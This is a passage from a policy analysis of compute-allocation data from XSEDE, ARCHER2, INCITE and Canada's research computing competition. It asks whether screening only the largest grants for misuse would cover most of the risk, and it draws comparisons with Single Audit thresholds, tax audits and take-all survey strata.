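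INCITE's awards are similar in size because the programme asks for projects of a certain size. According to ALCF, the Argonne counterpart of OLCF, individual awards typically range from 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on Aurora and Frontier, and 31 of the 46 Frontier awards fall in that range. For 2027, INCITE's *Call for Proposals* anticipates awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, and applicants who want more have to be very explicit about why. The distribution is missing both tails because a researcher who needs 5,000 node-hours would go elsewhere and one who wants 10 million has been discouraged from asking.

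How INCITE handles excess demand may also matter. It rejected nearly half of its proposals and gave accepted projects about 910,000 node-hours on average, close to the average request of 990,000. Canada, by contrast, spread its GPU time thinly, meeting less than a third of demand. INCITE does support smaller projects through an early-career track, which had 14 awards for 2026. If these awards used the full 10% of time reserved for them, they were about half the size of the others on average.

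### Why pooling programmes makes the picture more unequal

Awards within a programme that has a high minimum can look fairly equal because applicants who need less compute go to other programmes. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* describes the programme's awards as often 100 times greater than those of more generally available programmes.

Suppose one programme makes 75 awards of 800,000 node-hours each, for a total of 60 million, and another makes 1,000 awards of 8,000 each, for a total of 8 million. Within each programme all awards are the same size, so the largest tenth account for a tenth of the compute and the Gini coefficient is zero. When the two programmes are combined, the 75 large awards are 7% of all awards but account for 88% of the compute.

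The Gini coefficient of the combined list is easy to work out. When awards come in only two sizes, the Lorenz curve consists of two straight lines, which gives

G = S − p,

where p is the fraction of awards that are large and S is the share of compute they hold. Here that is 0.88 − 0.07, or 0.81, which is close to XSEDE's figure of at least 0.83. All of this inequality lies between the programmes. In reality, awards also vary within each programme, and the combined Gini would be higher still.

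The actual GPU awards differ in scale by at least this much. The smallest Frontier award in the 2026 list is 250,000 node-hours, or a million GPU-hours. If each GPU counted as the older A100 under Canada's weighting, that would be about 460 RGU-years, or 3% of all the GPU time Canada awarded in 2025. On the same assumption, AuroraGPT's award on Aurora would be about 8,200 RGU-years, or 60% of Canada's total, and the dairy and poultry project's award would be about one forty-fifth of the smallest Frontier award. These comparisons are only rough, because the chips are of different makes and the Canadian guide's weights for the A100 and H100 differ by a factor of three.

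A percentile of one programme's list is a poor guide for setting a cut-off. If INCITE closely reviewed only the largest tenth of its Frontier awards, it would examine five projects, cover 18% of the awarded time and miss 41 other awards that are all large by other programmes' standards. A national cut-off in common units would probably catch nearly every INCITE award and very few others. INCITE could adopt one fairly easily, since it has only 75 projects and its panels already spend four months on the proposals. But it would need to know how its node-hours compare with other programmes' units, and someone would have to set the national figure.

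Reviewing every INCITE award would still leave 40% of the time on these machines outside the review. Some of that time is awarded through the Director's Discretionary programme, which gives newcomers early access so they can collect benchmark results before applying. These projects would need their own check.

### What happens when a programme adds many small users

Public programmes often aim to reach more researchers, including those who have never used a supercomputer. How this affects concentration depends on whether one measures it over a fixed number of projects or a fixed percentage of them.

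Adding many small projects to a programme can lower the share of compute held by the ten largest projects while raising the share held by the largest tenth. On ARCHER2, the average EPSRC pump-priming project has about 1,150 CUs for the quarter. If the machine took on another 1,000 projects of this size, they would need 1.15 million CUs, and the ten largest projects' share of the total would fall from 72% to 66%. The share held by the largest tenth would rise from 83% to 91%, because a tenth of the list would now be 119 projects instead of 19. For a team with time to review ten proposals, the relevant measure is the share held by the ten largest.

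More generally, suppose a programme has a total of T and its k largest projects hold a share S. If it adds N small projects of size s, the share of those k projects becomes

S × T / (T + Ns).

The result is the same if the machine doesn't grow and the operator makes room by scaling down every award, old and new, by the same factor.

Only a very large number of new small projects would change the outcome much. With 10,000 more pump-priming projects, ARCHER2's ten largest would hold 38% of the compute, and the new projects would hold 48%. Fitting them in would require a machine nearly twice the size, or cutting every award, including the new ones, by almost half. A programme can therefore add hundreds of small users, and its existing cut-off will still cover nearly as large a share of the compute. If it adds ten thousand, the cut-off will leave about half of the compute unreviewed, and lowering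 it will help only if somebody reads thousands of requests.

This arithmetic assumes that the new projects stay small. Some would grow and apply for larger awards, which is one reason to give out small ones. Canada's competition gives some idea of the pace. Applications rose from 366 in 2016 to 702 in 2025, even though the Alliance has raised its minimum request to limit them. If requests also grew, a cut-off fixed in RGU-years would catch more projects every year, and GPU requests to the Alliance nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

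### Comparing the programmes

Totals from different programmes must be converted to the same unit and period before they can be ranked together. Even within DiRAC, which provides computing for UK research in fields such as astronomy and particle physics, the units may not match. It has three services with different designs, and its *Project Allocations* warns that hours on different services may not be directly comparable. One project on that list has 16 million processor hours from April 2026 to March 2029. If the hours are spread evenly and DiRAC counts them per core, this is about 1.3 million core-hours a quarter, or some 10,400 hours on a 128-core node like ARCHER2's. The award would rank about 63rd on ARCHER2's list, although 16 million hours sounds like more than ARCHER2's entire quarterly allocation.

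Top shares are easier to compare than totals because the units cancel out, but they still depend on what each programme counts as an award. In the table below, the XSEDE share for the largest tenth comes from the fitted log-normal curve, and the INCITE rows cover 67 of the 75 projects.

| Programme and period | Unit | Awards | Total | Largest award | Largest tenth of awards | Can the shares be compared? |
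|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSEDE, July 2011 to December 2016 | SU, differs by machine | 13,226 | 7,921 million | At most 2% | About 81% | Only roughly with ARCHER2; awards accumulate over five years and each machine counts separately |
| ARCHER2, April to June 2026 | CU (node-hour) | 186 | 12.45 million | 19% | 83% | Only roughly with XSEDE; consortia count as single projects |
| INCITE on Frontier, 2026 | Frontier node-hour | 46 | 33.8 million | 4% | 18% | With Aurora only; small applicants go to other programmes |
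| INCITE on Aurora, 2026 | Aurora node-hour | 33 | 24.9 million | 12% | 25% | With Frontier only, for the same reason |
| INCITE on Polaris, 2026 | Polaris node-hour | 14 | 2.2 million | 14% | 14% | No; a tenth of the list is a single award |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada, GPU awards, 2025 | RGU-year | Not in the annual report (702 applications) | 13,673 | Not in the annual report | Not in the annual report | No; needs the separate project list |

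## What the largest grants contain and how use departs from the award

A reviewer who read the proposals for ARCHER2's ten largest projects would have covered 72% of the machine's allocated time. But nine of those ten projects are consortia, which apply by arguing that a research field needs computing, and whose members decide later which simulations to run. The size of an award also only roughly indicates how much computing people do, and some people need no award.

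### How a consortium divides its time

ARCHER2 lists eight EPSRC consortia, in fields such as turbulence and materials chemistry. Three more belong to the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and cover the oceans, the atmosphere and the solid earth.

From April to June 2026, these eleven held 73% of the allocated time and ran 868,270 of the machine's 1.14 million jobs. The atmospheric and polar consortium (project code n02) ran 534,474 of them, an average of about four a minute, which is too many for anyone to review one by one. Its jobs averaged three node-hours each, while the turbulence consortium's 13,003 jobs averaged 117. Weather and climate researchers probably split each simulation into many short jobs, so n02's job count is a poor guide to how many separate pieces of research it supports.

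The largest consortium, for materials chemistry (code e05), held 2.4 million CUs for the quarter. According to the Materials Chemistry Consortium's *Join MCC*, a group leader applies to join with a two-page summary of the research and may present it to the other members. Once admitted, the leader can request accounts for the rest of the group. Every six months the leaders submit proposals, an executive committee assesses them, and the time is shared out at a one-day meeting. The Plasma HEC Consortium gives all its users a small shared budget for test runs before they have a project of their own.

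NERC decides more of the allocation itself than EPSRC, whose call for proposals, *High end computing consortia research*, leaves the distribution to each consortium. Under NERC's access policy (NERC, 2025), its steering committee awards time to each applicant, and the consortium leaders manage those awards. The 2.2 million CUs under n02 are therefore made up of separate awards that a national committee has already considered individually.

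Decisions about who may log in are spread even more widely. EPCC, a centre at the University of Edinburgh, runs the ARCHER2 machine. Its *SAFE for PIs and Project Managers* describes the website that ARCHER2 projects use to manage their people and time. All of a project's time starts in a general budget that every member can use. The PI can move some of it into smaller groups, each with its own budget, or hold it in a reserve.

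A newcomer needs only the name of the machine and the project's code to request access. A project manager then sees the person's name, email address, nationality, institution and department, and accepts or rejects the request. EPCC calls this the "last chance to stop someone who should not be there" and suggests taking a few seconds over it. The PI can appoint any number of project managers, and managers of the smaller groups can also admit people. In a big consortium, the person who admits a student may never have met the person who signed the proposal.

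ARCHER2's public project table lists jobs and CUs but not people, so an outsider can't tell how many users e05 has. EPCC could count them, because it requires every user to have a personal account and forbids sharing accounts. The number of users on an ordinary project is easier to estimate, because EPSRC (2024) told applicants that only the core team named on the proposal could use the time. EPSRC also asked consortium members to explain why they were not applying through their consortium, which pushes individual requests into the large shared awards.

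A cut-off of about 31,500 CUs for the quarter would select ARCHER2's 44 largest projects, which hold 95% of the allocated time. But if a misuse reviewer can learn little from the proposals of the eleven consortia among them, the review effectively covers only the other 33 projects, which hold 22%. Covering the consortia would require reading what members submit inside each one. The materials chemistry award is large enough to contain 76 shares above the cut-off, but it may contain none if its leaders divide it finely.

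Simakov and colleagues found that users under the top 1% of XSEDE allocations were more likely than XSEDE users overall to run well-known community programs, such as WRF for weather and NAMD for molecular simulations, and less likely to run custom or unidentified code. Their jobs were only modestly bigger, averaging 136 cores instead of 88, and lasted about as long. A reviewer can compare a request to run NAMD with what other NAMD users do. This would help less with AI training, where the same standard software can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

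### Science gateways

A science gateway is a website that lets people run particular scientific programs on a supercomputer without an account on it. Gateways consumed only about 3% of XSEDE's computing, but Simakov and colleagues found that from 2015 they had more active users than the machines had direct users. On these figures, the average gateway user consumed less than about a thirtieth as much computing as the average direct user.

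*A Science Gateway for Atomic and Molecular Physics* (2020) describes how one of these gateways worked. Anyone could register with a username, password and working email address, and the gateway's administrator then decided whether to grant access. Approved users' jobs reached XSEDE through a shared "community login". The administrators could monitor everything users ran, so they knew who was doing what, but the programme that awarded the time did not.

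A gateway puts thousands of near-strangers behind one award, but its administrators choose which programs they can run. A site for atomic physics is of little use to someone who wants to train a language model. Reviewing the list of programs carefully once would therefore probably achieve more than vetting each user. A gateway that let people upload their own code would need the same treatment as a consortium.

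### Awards that go unused, and one that ran far over

The table below covers XSEDE's allocations from July 2011 to December 2016, ranked by award. Simakov and colleagues report how many were never used and what percentage of the awarded time projects used. The last column is that percentage multiplied by the size of each group.

| Group | Never used | Awarded SUs that projects used | Share of all SUs awarded | Share of all SUs used |
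|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 133 | 0 | 97% | 36% | 39% |
| Largest 662 | 3 | 96% | 69% | 75% |
| Largest 3,525 | 594 | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Smallest 3,512 | 1,923 | 39% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All 13,226 | 4,688 | 89% | 100% | 100% |

More than a third of the allocations went completely unused, including over half of the smallest ones. Campus champions left 77% of theirs untouched. Each machine's allocation counts separately, so some of these unused allocations belonged to projects that ran on other machines. Even so, a programme that closely reviewed every small award would spend much of its effort on work that never ran.

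The figures also support reviewing the largest grants. Large projects use nearly everything they receive, so the computing time used is even more concentrated than the time awarded. Reviewing the largest 662 allocations would have covered 75% of the time used, compared with 69% of the time awarded.

A few projects use far more than they were awarded. One XSEDE project in the social and behavioural sciences had an award of 3 million SUs on the Open Science Grid, a network for running huge numbers of small jobs, and exceeded it by more than 2,000%. It used over 60 million SUs, more than three times the median award in XSEDE's top 1%, but had been reviewed for an award less than a twentieth of that size. Simakov and colleagues think the operator's policy probably allowed this. Of the grid's 463 allocations, 403 went unused, yet total use came to 111% of the time awarded.

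### Uncharged time on ARCHER2

ARCHER2's figures for the second quarter of 2026 list a small project, e988, with about 1,870 CUs allocated and about 37,800 used. It ranks around 100th by award and 36th by use. Only 1,672 of the CUs it used counted against its award, so the project stayed within it. The rest was uncharged time, which comes from a low-priority queue or from periods when the operators switch charging off.

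ARCHER2's reports spread each award evenly over its term, which can account for part of such a gap. If an award lasts L days and d of them fall in the quarter, a project that spends the whole award in that quarter will appear to have used L/d times its allocation, even though it hasn't exceeded the award. The ratio can reach four for a year-long award and two for a six-month award, and it can be far higher when only a few days of an award fall in the quarter. One project is listed with 0.2 CUs allocated and 2,207 used, most likely because its award was expiring or was only a token one.

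Scaling cannot explain e988's usage. The list classes e988 as a pump-priming project, and ARCHER2's access rules, which applied until the service ended on 20 November 2026, capped such awards at 4,000 CUs over six months. Spending all 4,000 CUs in the quarter would have brought the project to only about twice its stated allocation, but it used twenty times that allocation.

When ARCHER2 (2021) introduced the low-priority queue, each user could run one free job at a time on up to 256 nodes whenever the machine had room. A user running continuously at that size would reach e988's uncharged total in about six days. The operators also held Capability Days, when users could test very large jobs without charge. In a preparatory session in September 2026, ARCHER2 (2026) offered free jobs of up to an hour on 256 to 1,024 nodes. A one-hour job on 1,024 nodes uses 1,024 CUs, more than half of e988's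 allocation for the quarter.

Most of the uncharged computing still went to projects that were already large. It made up 17% of all use in the quarter, and the eleven consortia accounted for about 80% of it. The turbulence consortium alone took more than a third of the uncharged computing, which brought its total use to one and a half times its allocation. The 44 largest projects by award accounted for 96% of all use on the machine, almost the same as their 95% share of the awards. A programme could therefore ignore cases like e988 when assessing its overall coverage, but not when assessing what a particular small project can do.

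### Computing without an award

The gap between award and use is much wider in Canada, because an award mainly gives a group's jobs higher priority. Groups without an award can still opportunistically use as much compute as the competition's minimum request by keeping jobs in the queue, tolerating longer waits, and submitting short jobs that use few processors.

The 2025 competition left 5,802 RGU-years of GPU capacity unawarded. That is enough for 232 groups, equal to about a third of the number of applications, to use the minimum of 25 RGU-years each. How the time is divided depends on who queues for it. The pool may also be larger, because applicants tend to leave some of their GPU time idle, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada.

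In 2025 the Alliance gave no processor award to applications that scored below 2.1 out of 5, but those researchers could still use the machines opportunistically. If misuse reviewers only refused an award, the applicant could likewise run the same jobs a little later. To prevent that, they would have to suspend the applicant's account or bar the particular work.

Other centres have similar arrangements. At Pawsey, an Australian centre, a project that exceeds its quarterly allocation can keep running at lower priority, and Pawsey's *Jobs Have Low Priority* describes the extra time as a bonus. Sulis' *Low priority jobs* says that projects on that UK machine can have an "essentially infinite" budget for low-priority GPU jobs, and that each project's managers decide who may use it. A cut-off based only on awards will miss this time, however low the programme sets it.

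### Which projects last

How often a programme needs to repeat its reviews depends on whether the same projects stay large from year to year. Hart (2012), in *Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community*, followed individuals and project teams through XSEDE's accounting records to test the common belief that a fixed set of users dominates. He found that large consumers tended somewhat to remain large, but that there was much more movement than people assumed. Projects in the long tail were more often short-lived.

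An annual review would suit the large consumers reasonably well, because many will return and the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. Programmes already review merit and efficiency in a similar way. According to NERC (2021), a NERC project that continued for several years submitted only a light-touch form after the first year. An annual review would often come too late for small projects, which may have finished by then, so any check on them has to take place when they start.

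A long-running project may still have new people in it every year. *TAS view of XSEDE users and usage* reports that many XSEDE users came and went each year while a core stayed for many years, and that job submission shifted from faculty to students and postdocs. Simakov and colleagues found that faculty ran only about 10% of jobs by 2017, down from about 40% in 2011. The professor whose record reassured a reviewer three years ago probably isn't running the jobs now. When reviewers reassess a large project, they should therefore ask who has joined as well as whether the research plan has changed.

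These findings come from XSEDE's early and middle years, before AI training took up much of the time on public machines. *Measuring XSEDE*, which covers nearly two decades of records, again found many short-term users, but also signs that a growing share of projects were using the machines for longer. If that trend has continued, fewer small projects will have ended by the time of an annual review.

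### Award, use or use per person

On XSEDE and ARCHER2, awards predicted well where most of the computing would happen, so the main cut-off should be based on the award. For a consortium, it should apply to the share that each group leader receives. The consortium's committee or NERC's already holds the proposals for those shares, and a programme could make access to them a condition of the award.

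The same cut-off should then apply to actual use, measured as a running total that includes uncharged time and people with no award. This would add little work on a machine like ARCHER2. In the quarter described above, only four projects with awards below 31,500 CUs, including e988, used more than 31,500 CUs, and together they accounted for about 1% of use. In Canada, where so much GPU time is outside the competition, a running total would probably catch many more groups, and it is the only one of these measures that would catch those without an award.

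The drawback is that a project reaches the cut-off only after it has done that much computing. A user with 256 nodes could reach it in about five days, so the programme would have to check the totals daily rather than quarterly and be able to hold back further jobs.

Per-person usage totals are better suited to choosing whom to question within a large project than to deciding which projects to review. They seem useful for consortia, where one award covers many people. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva, 2022) draws on two years of hourly samples from Summit, a large machine at Oak Ridge. Of the machine's 1,967 users, 29 submitted more than half of the jobs, and those jobs used over 82% of the node-hours. Asking 29 people what they are running would be manageable. But one postdoc may submit jobs for a whole team, and a gateway's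 community login would look like a single enormous user. Someone who wanted to stay below a personal limit could get a colleague to submit half the jobs.

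## What review costs and what selecting by size has achieved in audits

The cost of each review limits how many a programme can afford, whichever measure of size it uses. Whether the reviews are worth the money depends on what reviewers find. Compute programmes have published a little about the cost of merit review. The best evidence on what selecting by size achieves comes from auditors of public grants and tax returns, who have selected this way for decades.

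### Why small requests cost nearly as much to review as large ones

To judge a request, a reviewer has to read the proposal, work out what the method does and learn who the applicants are. This takes about as long for a grant of 2,000 GPU-hours as for one of 200,000. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada sets a ten-page limit for every application in its yearly competition, whatever the amount requested.

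If every review costs the same amount F, reviewing a grant of x hours costs F/x per hour of compute, which halves each time the grant doubles in size. In the ten-grant example, reviewing the largest grant would cover 60% of the compute, while reviewing the five smallest would cover 8%. If a review took ten hours of a specialist's time at C$100 an hour (both figures are invented), it would cost C$1,000, which is 0.1% of a C$1 million award but a third of a C$3,000 award.

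Programmes put more review effort into large requests. If XSEDE typically gave four reviewers to a request for 10 million SUs and two to a request for a million, ten times the compute took twice the reviewers. Review effort then grew roughly as size to the power 0.3, and the effort per SU fell by a factor of five. The full panel also discussed the large requests, so the true power was higher, but large requests still take less effort per SU as long as the power is below 1.

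Misuse review might be a little different. Checking the people takes longer for a project with forty users than for one with two, and a consortium contains many separate projects that someone would have to read. But working out whether a protein model could help a poisoner takes the same amount of thought however many GPU-hours the training needs. Reviewing an ordinary project therefore probably takes about the same effort however much compute it uses.

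### How Canada limits the number of applications

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada relies on more than 100 volunteer experts from Canadian universities to score applications, and in 2025 it received 702. If two experts read each application, each expert would read an average of up to about 14.

The actual review load is lighter because some applications skip peer review. Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, a group can renew its award with a short progress report for up to two years in a row. The Alliance reuses the original score, which must have been above 2.0 out of 5, and the group can't ask for more processor or GPU time than the Alliance offers it. Technical staff still check the request. This saves effort on projects of any size by relying on an earlier review.

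The Alliance also sets a minimum request, partly to control how many applications need peer review. The minimum was 50 core-years or 10 GPU-years in 2023 (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, *2023 Resource Allocations Competition Results*, 2023) and rose to 200 core-years or 25 RGU-years the following year (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*, 2024). The minimums can be compared in dollars because the Alliance publishes a value for each unit, based on average capital and running costs.

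| Year | Processor minimum | Value | GPU minimum | Value | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 core-years | C$5,200 | 10 GPU-years | C$25,600 | 707 |
| 2024 | 200 core-years | C$21,500 | 25 RGU-years | C$28,600 | 670 |
| 2025 | 200 core-years | C$21,900 | 25 RGU-years | C$29,200 | 702 |

The processor minimum roughly quadrupled in value, while the GPU minimum rose by only 12%. Measured in hardware, the GPU minimum hardly changed. The Alliance's 2,416 GPUs in 2024 counted as 6,164 RGUs, or about 2.55 each, so the old minimum of ten GPUs equaled 25.5 RGUs on average. For a group using A100 chips, which count as 4 RGUs each, the minimum fell from ten chips to just over six. Most of the groups that dropped out of the competition in 2024 therefore probably wanted processor time.

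Applications fell by 37 that year, or 5%. (The figure is 77 in the text of the 2024 results, but the yearly totals in the same document differ by 37.) The Alliance attributes the fall mainly to the higher minimum, though it is hard to know how many applications there would have been without it. Applications had grown by 10% a year in 2021 and 2022, then fallen by 1% in 2023. The higher minimum kept out 37 applications if the total would otherwise have stayed flat, or about 108 if growth would have returned to 10%. The total rose by 32 the following year.

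That saving is modest for a fourfold increase in the processor minimum. Perhaps few applicants had been requesting less than the new minimum, or some of those who had been simply asked for more. A minimum gives applicants a reason to inflate their estimates, and the Alliance already finds that most overestimate their GPU needs.

Groups below the minimum can still compute opportunistically, and in 2023 the Alliance aimed to keep 20% of its capacity for use without an award. This makes sense for merit review, because the worst outcome is that some hours go to weak science. Someone concerned about misuse would object, because a group willing to wait in queues can use C$29,000 worth of GPU time without any peer reviewer having read its plans.

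### What one review costs in the United States

In November, ACCESS (2024) reported that the latest round for its largest class, Maximize, had drawn 91 proposals from 58 principal investigators. A month later, it reported that 90 projects had received time in the round that closed in September. If both notices describe the same round, as their dates suggest, all but one proposal received some time. The projects shared almost 1.6 billion CPU-hours and over 4 million GPU-hours, an average of about 18 million CPU-hours and 44,000 GPU-hours each. The average project got 90% of what it requested.

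The panel therefore mostly adjusted requests rather than rejecting them. A misuse reviewer would likewise see mostly respectable proposals, and would be looking for a very rare exception. She would need to check only 58 lead investigators for the 91 proposals.

ACCESS's *Get Involved* says that Maximize reviewers typically receive three to five ten-page proposals for each half-yearly meeting. When ACCESS (2022) was recruiting its first panel, it told potential reviewers to expect up to ten requests per round and about six hours for each meeting, plus reading time, which it did not estimate. It offered them an honorarium.

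A merit review of a large request probably takes roughly 10 to 30 hours of expert time. A six-hour meeting shared among four proposals comes to an hour and a half per proposal for each reviewer. If three reviewers handle each proposal, and each spends four hours reading it and writing comments, the total is 16.5 hours. With two hours each, the total would be 10.5, and with eight it would be 28.5. The three-page requests in the class below must take much less, since they involve no half-yearly meeting and reviewers return their comments within two weeks.

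Administration adds little to the cost of review. *XSEDE Return on Investment Data and Analysis (July 2014 to August 2019)*, by Costa, Wernert and colleagues (2020), lists $383,310 and 2.35 full-time staff for XSEDE's allocations service in the year to August 2019, about 2% of the programme's spending. The figure for the year to June 2015 was $450,000. XSEDE made an average of about 2,400 allocations a year in that period, so the $450,000 works out at roughly $190 for each project's award on one machine.

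XSEDE awarded computing time worth $7.3 million in summer 2018, apparently in one of its quarterly rounds, according to insideHPC's *XSEDE allocates $7.3M worth of computing time to U.S. Researchers* (2018). A quarter of that year's staff cost was about $95,000, or 1.3% of the value awarded. Staff costs were low because volunteers did much of the reading. XSEDE wrote into its allocations charter that the process should respect reviewers' time as well as the programme's own budget.

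Costa and colleagues also asked computing centres how many staff they would need to provide the same service themselves. In the year to August 2019, the four centres most closely tied to XSEDE estimated 2.4 each on average, about as many as XSEDE employed to do it for everyone. Nobody tested these estimates, and a centre might exaggerate to be polite to a programme it benefits from. If the estimates are even roughly right, much of the cost comes from having a process at all, and one misuse team serving several machines would be far cheaper than a team at each centre.

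No compute programme seems to have published how many hours or how much money an intensive misuse review takes. Merit review is the nearest guide, but a misuse review could take more or less than that. A misuse reviewer can skip the pages on how well the code scales, which a merit panel reads closely, but may need to interview the applicants or consult a specialist in toxins or network security. ACCESS already allows outside reviewers to comment when nobody on the panel has the right expertise, so specialists could be consulted this way. It is less clear whether they would volunteer for this work.

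### What the Single Audit gave up by raising its threshold

Many organisations that spend US federal grant money, such as cities, universities and charities, must have a Single Audit in any year when their federal spending reaches a threshold set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. An independent auditor examines their accounts and checks whether they followed the conditions attached to the money.

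In 1996, the White House announced an increase in the threshold from $25,000 to $300,000, and a later revision raised it to $500,000. The Office of Management and Budget's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2013) raised it to $750,000. It rose to $1 million for fiscal years beginning on or after 1 October 2024, according to the State of Connecticut's *Federal and State Single Audit Updates*.

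OMB estimated that after the 2013 change about 5,000 organisations would no longer need an audit, while audits would still cover more than 99% of the federal dollars they had covered before. Each organisation that dropped out spent less than $750,000, so together they spent less than $3.75 billion. That limit is 0.6% of the roughly $600 billion in federal grants reported by the Journal of Accountancy, which supports OMB's estimate.

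OMB's experience strongly supports a size cut-off. It removed thousands of audits and lost less than 1% of its coverage, because federal money, like computing time, is heavily concentrated. But the 99% figure doesn't measure how much misspending auditors had been finding in those 5,000 organisations. If small charities keep worse books than large universities, the government gave up more than 0.6% of the misspending its audits could catch.

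The 2024 increase in the audit threshold did little more than keep up with inflation, since US consumer prices had risen by about a third since 2013. According to Thompson Grants' *OMB Proposes To Raise Single Audit Threshold to $1 Million*, OMB reviewed economic data as well as the audits that organisations had submitted. While inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold, a fixed cut-off in GPU-hours would represent more computation over time, because each new generation of chips does more in an hour.

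The Single Audit's threshold applies to an organisation's total spending from federal awards in a year, so dividing the money into many small grants doesn't avoid an audit. A compute programme could add a researcher's separate projects together in the same way.

Organisations below the threshold must still make their records available to the federal agency and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits on behalf of Congress. An organisation that passes federal money on to another should monitor the recipient whether or not the audit rules apply, as OMB notes in a passage quoted in Thompson Grants' *Audit Threshold Increases to $1M In Final Revisions to Subpart F*. The leaders of a computing consortium are in much the same position when they share out its computing time.

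Under the 1996 rules, auditors also chose which federal programmes to test partly by risk, not by size alone, as long as the tests covered at least half of the organisation's federal spending, or a quarter if the organisation was low-risk. OMB lowered these minimums to 40% and 20% in 2013. An auditor can skip a big programme with a clean record and test a smaller one that seems to have problems. A misuse reviewer could likewise spend an hour on a large climate model that has run for ten years and a week on a large new project in protein design.

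### What tax audits return at different incomes

Unlike the Single Audit figures, tax audit figures measure what the auditors found. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) uses internal records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to compare the cost of audits with the revenue they raised.

For tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17 on average. The return was about $3.20 for taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, and about $6.30 for the top 0.1%. Audits of richer people cost more, so the assumption of a flat cost per review doesn't hold here, but the extra revenue more than covered the extra cost.

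Boning and colleagues then used audits that the IRS had assigned at random to study their later effects. Audited taxpayers paid more in later years, and these extra payments came to at least three times what the audits themselves raised. With the extra payments included, a dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes returned more than $12, and a dollar spent auditing the lower half returned about $5.

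An agency with a fixed budget should therefore audit the people with the highest incomes first. But each dollar spent auditing the top tenth brought in only a little over twice as much as a dollar spent auditing the lower half, although incomes in the top tenth are many times higher. Audits of people with modest incomes still brought in several times what they cost, so an agency that examined only the richest tenth would leave a good deal of money uncollected.

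The IRS cut its audits by about 40% over these years, which allowed Boning and colleagues to estimate the return on additional audits. That return was higher than the average because each additional audit cost less than the average audit. The same might be true of misuse reviews in a compute programme, in which case a small pilot would overstate the cost of each review once staff are doing them routinely.

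### The take-all stratum

Statisticians who survey businesses have a similar problem, because a few firms account for most of the sales in an industry. A random sample that misses the biggest firm will give a badly wrong total. Statisticians therefore usually examine every firm above a certain size (the take-all stratum) and a random sample of the rest. They count each large firm once and weight the sampled small firms to represent those left out.

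Hidiroglou (1986), in *The Construction of a Self-Representing Stratum of Large Units in Survey Design*, showed how to place the boundary so that the survey examines as few firms as possible for a given precision. Suppose there are N units and the survey takes all of the largest t. Let Y be the total to be estimated, c the standard error that the survey will accept as a fraction of that total, and S² the variance among the N − t smaller units. By the usual formula for random sampling, the number of units to examine is

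n = t + (N − t)²S² / (c²Y² + (N − t)S²).

Including one more large unit with certainty adds 1 to the first term. In a heavy-tailed population, it also removes an extreme value from the remainder, which lowers S² and can shrink the random sample by more than 1. The best boundary is the value of t that minimizes n.

The ten-grant example shows how many reviews this can save. Suppose each project used exactly the hours it was awarded, and the programme wants to estimate the total hours used with a standard error of at most 10%. A plain random sample would have to include all ten projects, because leaving out even one gives a standard error of 19%. If the programme always examines the two largest, it needs only three of the other eight, and the standard error is about 9%.

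This design supports part of each view about where to look for misuse. It covers every large unit, as those who favour reviewing the largest grants would want, but it also includes some small ones. If a survey left out the small units, we could draw conclusions about them only by assuming that they resemble the large ones.

Selecting by size saves review work only if the quantity being estimated rises with grant size. If misuse were just as likely and just as harmful in a small grant as in a large one, always reviewing the largest grants wouldn't reduce the variance among the rest, and a simple random sample would work as well.

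A survey is also designed to estimate a total, whereas a misuse reviewer needs to find individual cases. If one small grant in 1,000 is misused, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a misused grant. A random sample can still put an upper bound on how common misuse might be. If reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen small grants and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, provided they would have recognised any misuse.

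### Where the comparison with money fails

A charity that receives $400,000 in federal grants can't misspend more than that, so OMB could raise its threshold with some confidence. Even if all 5,000 organisations had misspent every dollar, the loss would have been less than $3.75 billion.

Some misuse of computers is like this. A user who mines cryptocurrency on a public machine takes hours from the programme, so a small grant limits the damage. The audit evidence applies almost directly to this kind of misuse, and reviewing the largest grants is a sensible way to protect most of the machine time. But when the danger is what the user makes with the hours, the price of those hours doesn't limit the harm. A tool for breaking into hospital networks could do damage worth far more than the C$29,000 of GPU time that a Canadian group can use without an award.

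Auditors can also undo much of the damage. The tax agency bills for the unpaid tax with interest, and the government can demand misspent grant money back. But nobody can recall a harmful model once strangers have downloaded it. Keeping records open for later inspection is therefore a weaker safeguard for small compute grants than for small cash grants, although it would still help identify whoever was responsible.

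The deterrent effect of tax audits is less certain to carry over to compute grants. In the tax study, most of the benefit came from people who filed more honestly in the years after an audit. A researcher who is careless about who uses her project's accounts might likewise improve after a review. But later improvement doesn't help with someone who needs the machine only once, for a bad purpose. The chance of a check might still deter him beforehand, but studying people after a random audit doesn't measure that effect.

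The IRS can count the money its audits bring in, so it knows which ones pay. A programme that reviews proposals for misuse has no comparable figure. If a reviewer reads 200 proposals and finds nothing alarming, the programme can't tell whether there was nothing to find or she missed it. It could learn something about its reviewers by adding a few invented proposals, each with a hidden problem, and recording how many they catch and how many hours it takes them.

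## How much risk the top tier covers under different assumptions

A programme can't count the harm its reviews prevent, but it can work out how risk would have to vary with grant size for top-tier reviews to cover most of the risk. Whether they do depends mainly on how fast expected harm grows with grant size and how little compute a harmful project needs.

### Four factors behind each review

A review prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have misused the grant, the misuse would have hurt somebody, the reviewer stops it, and the applicant can't get the same compute elsewhere. The expected harm that a review prevents is the product

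chance of misuse × harm from misuse × chance that review stops it × chance that the applicant can't get the compute elsewhere.

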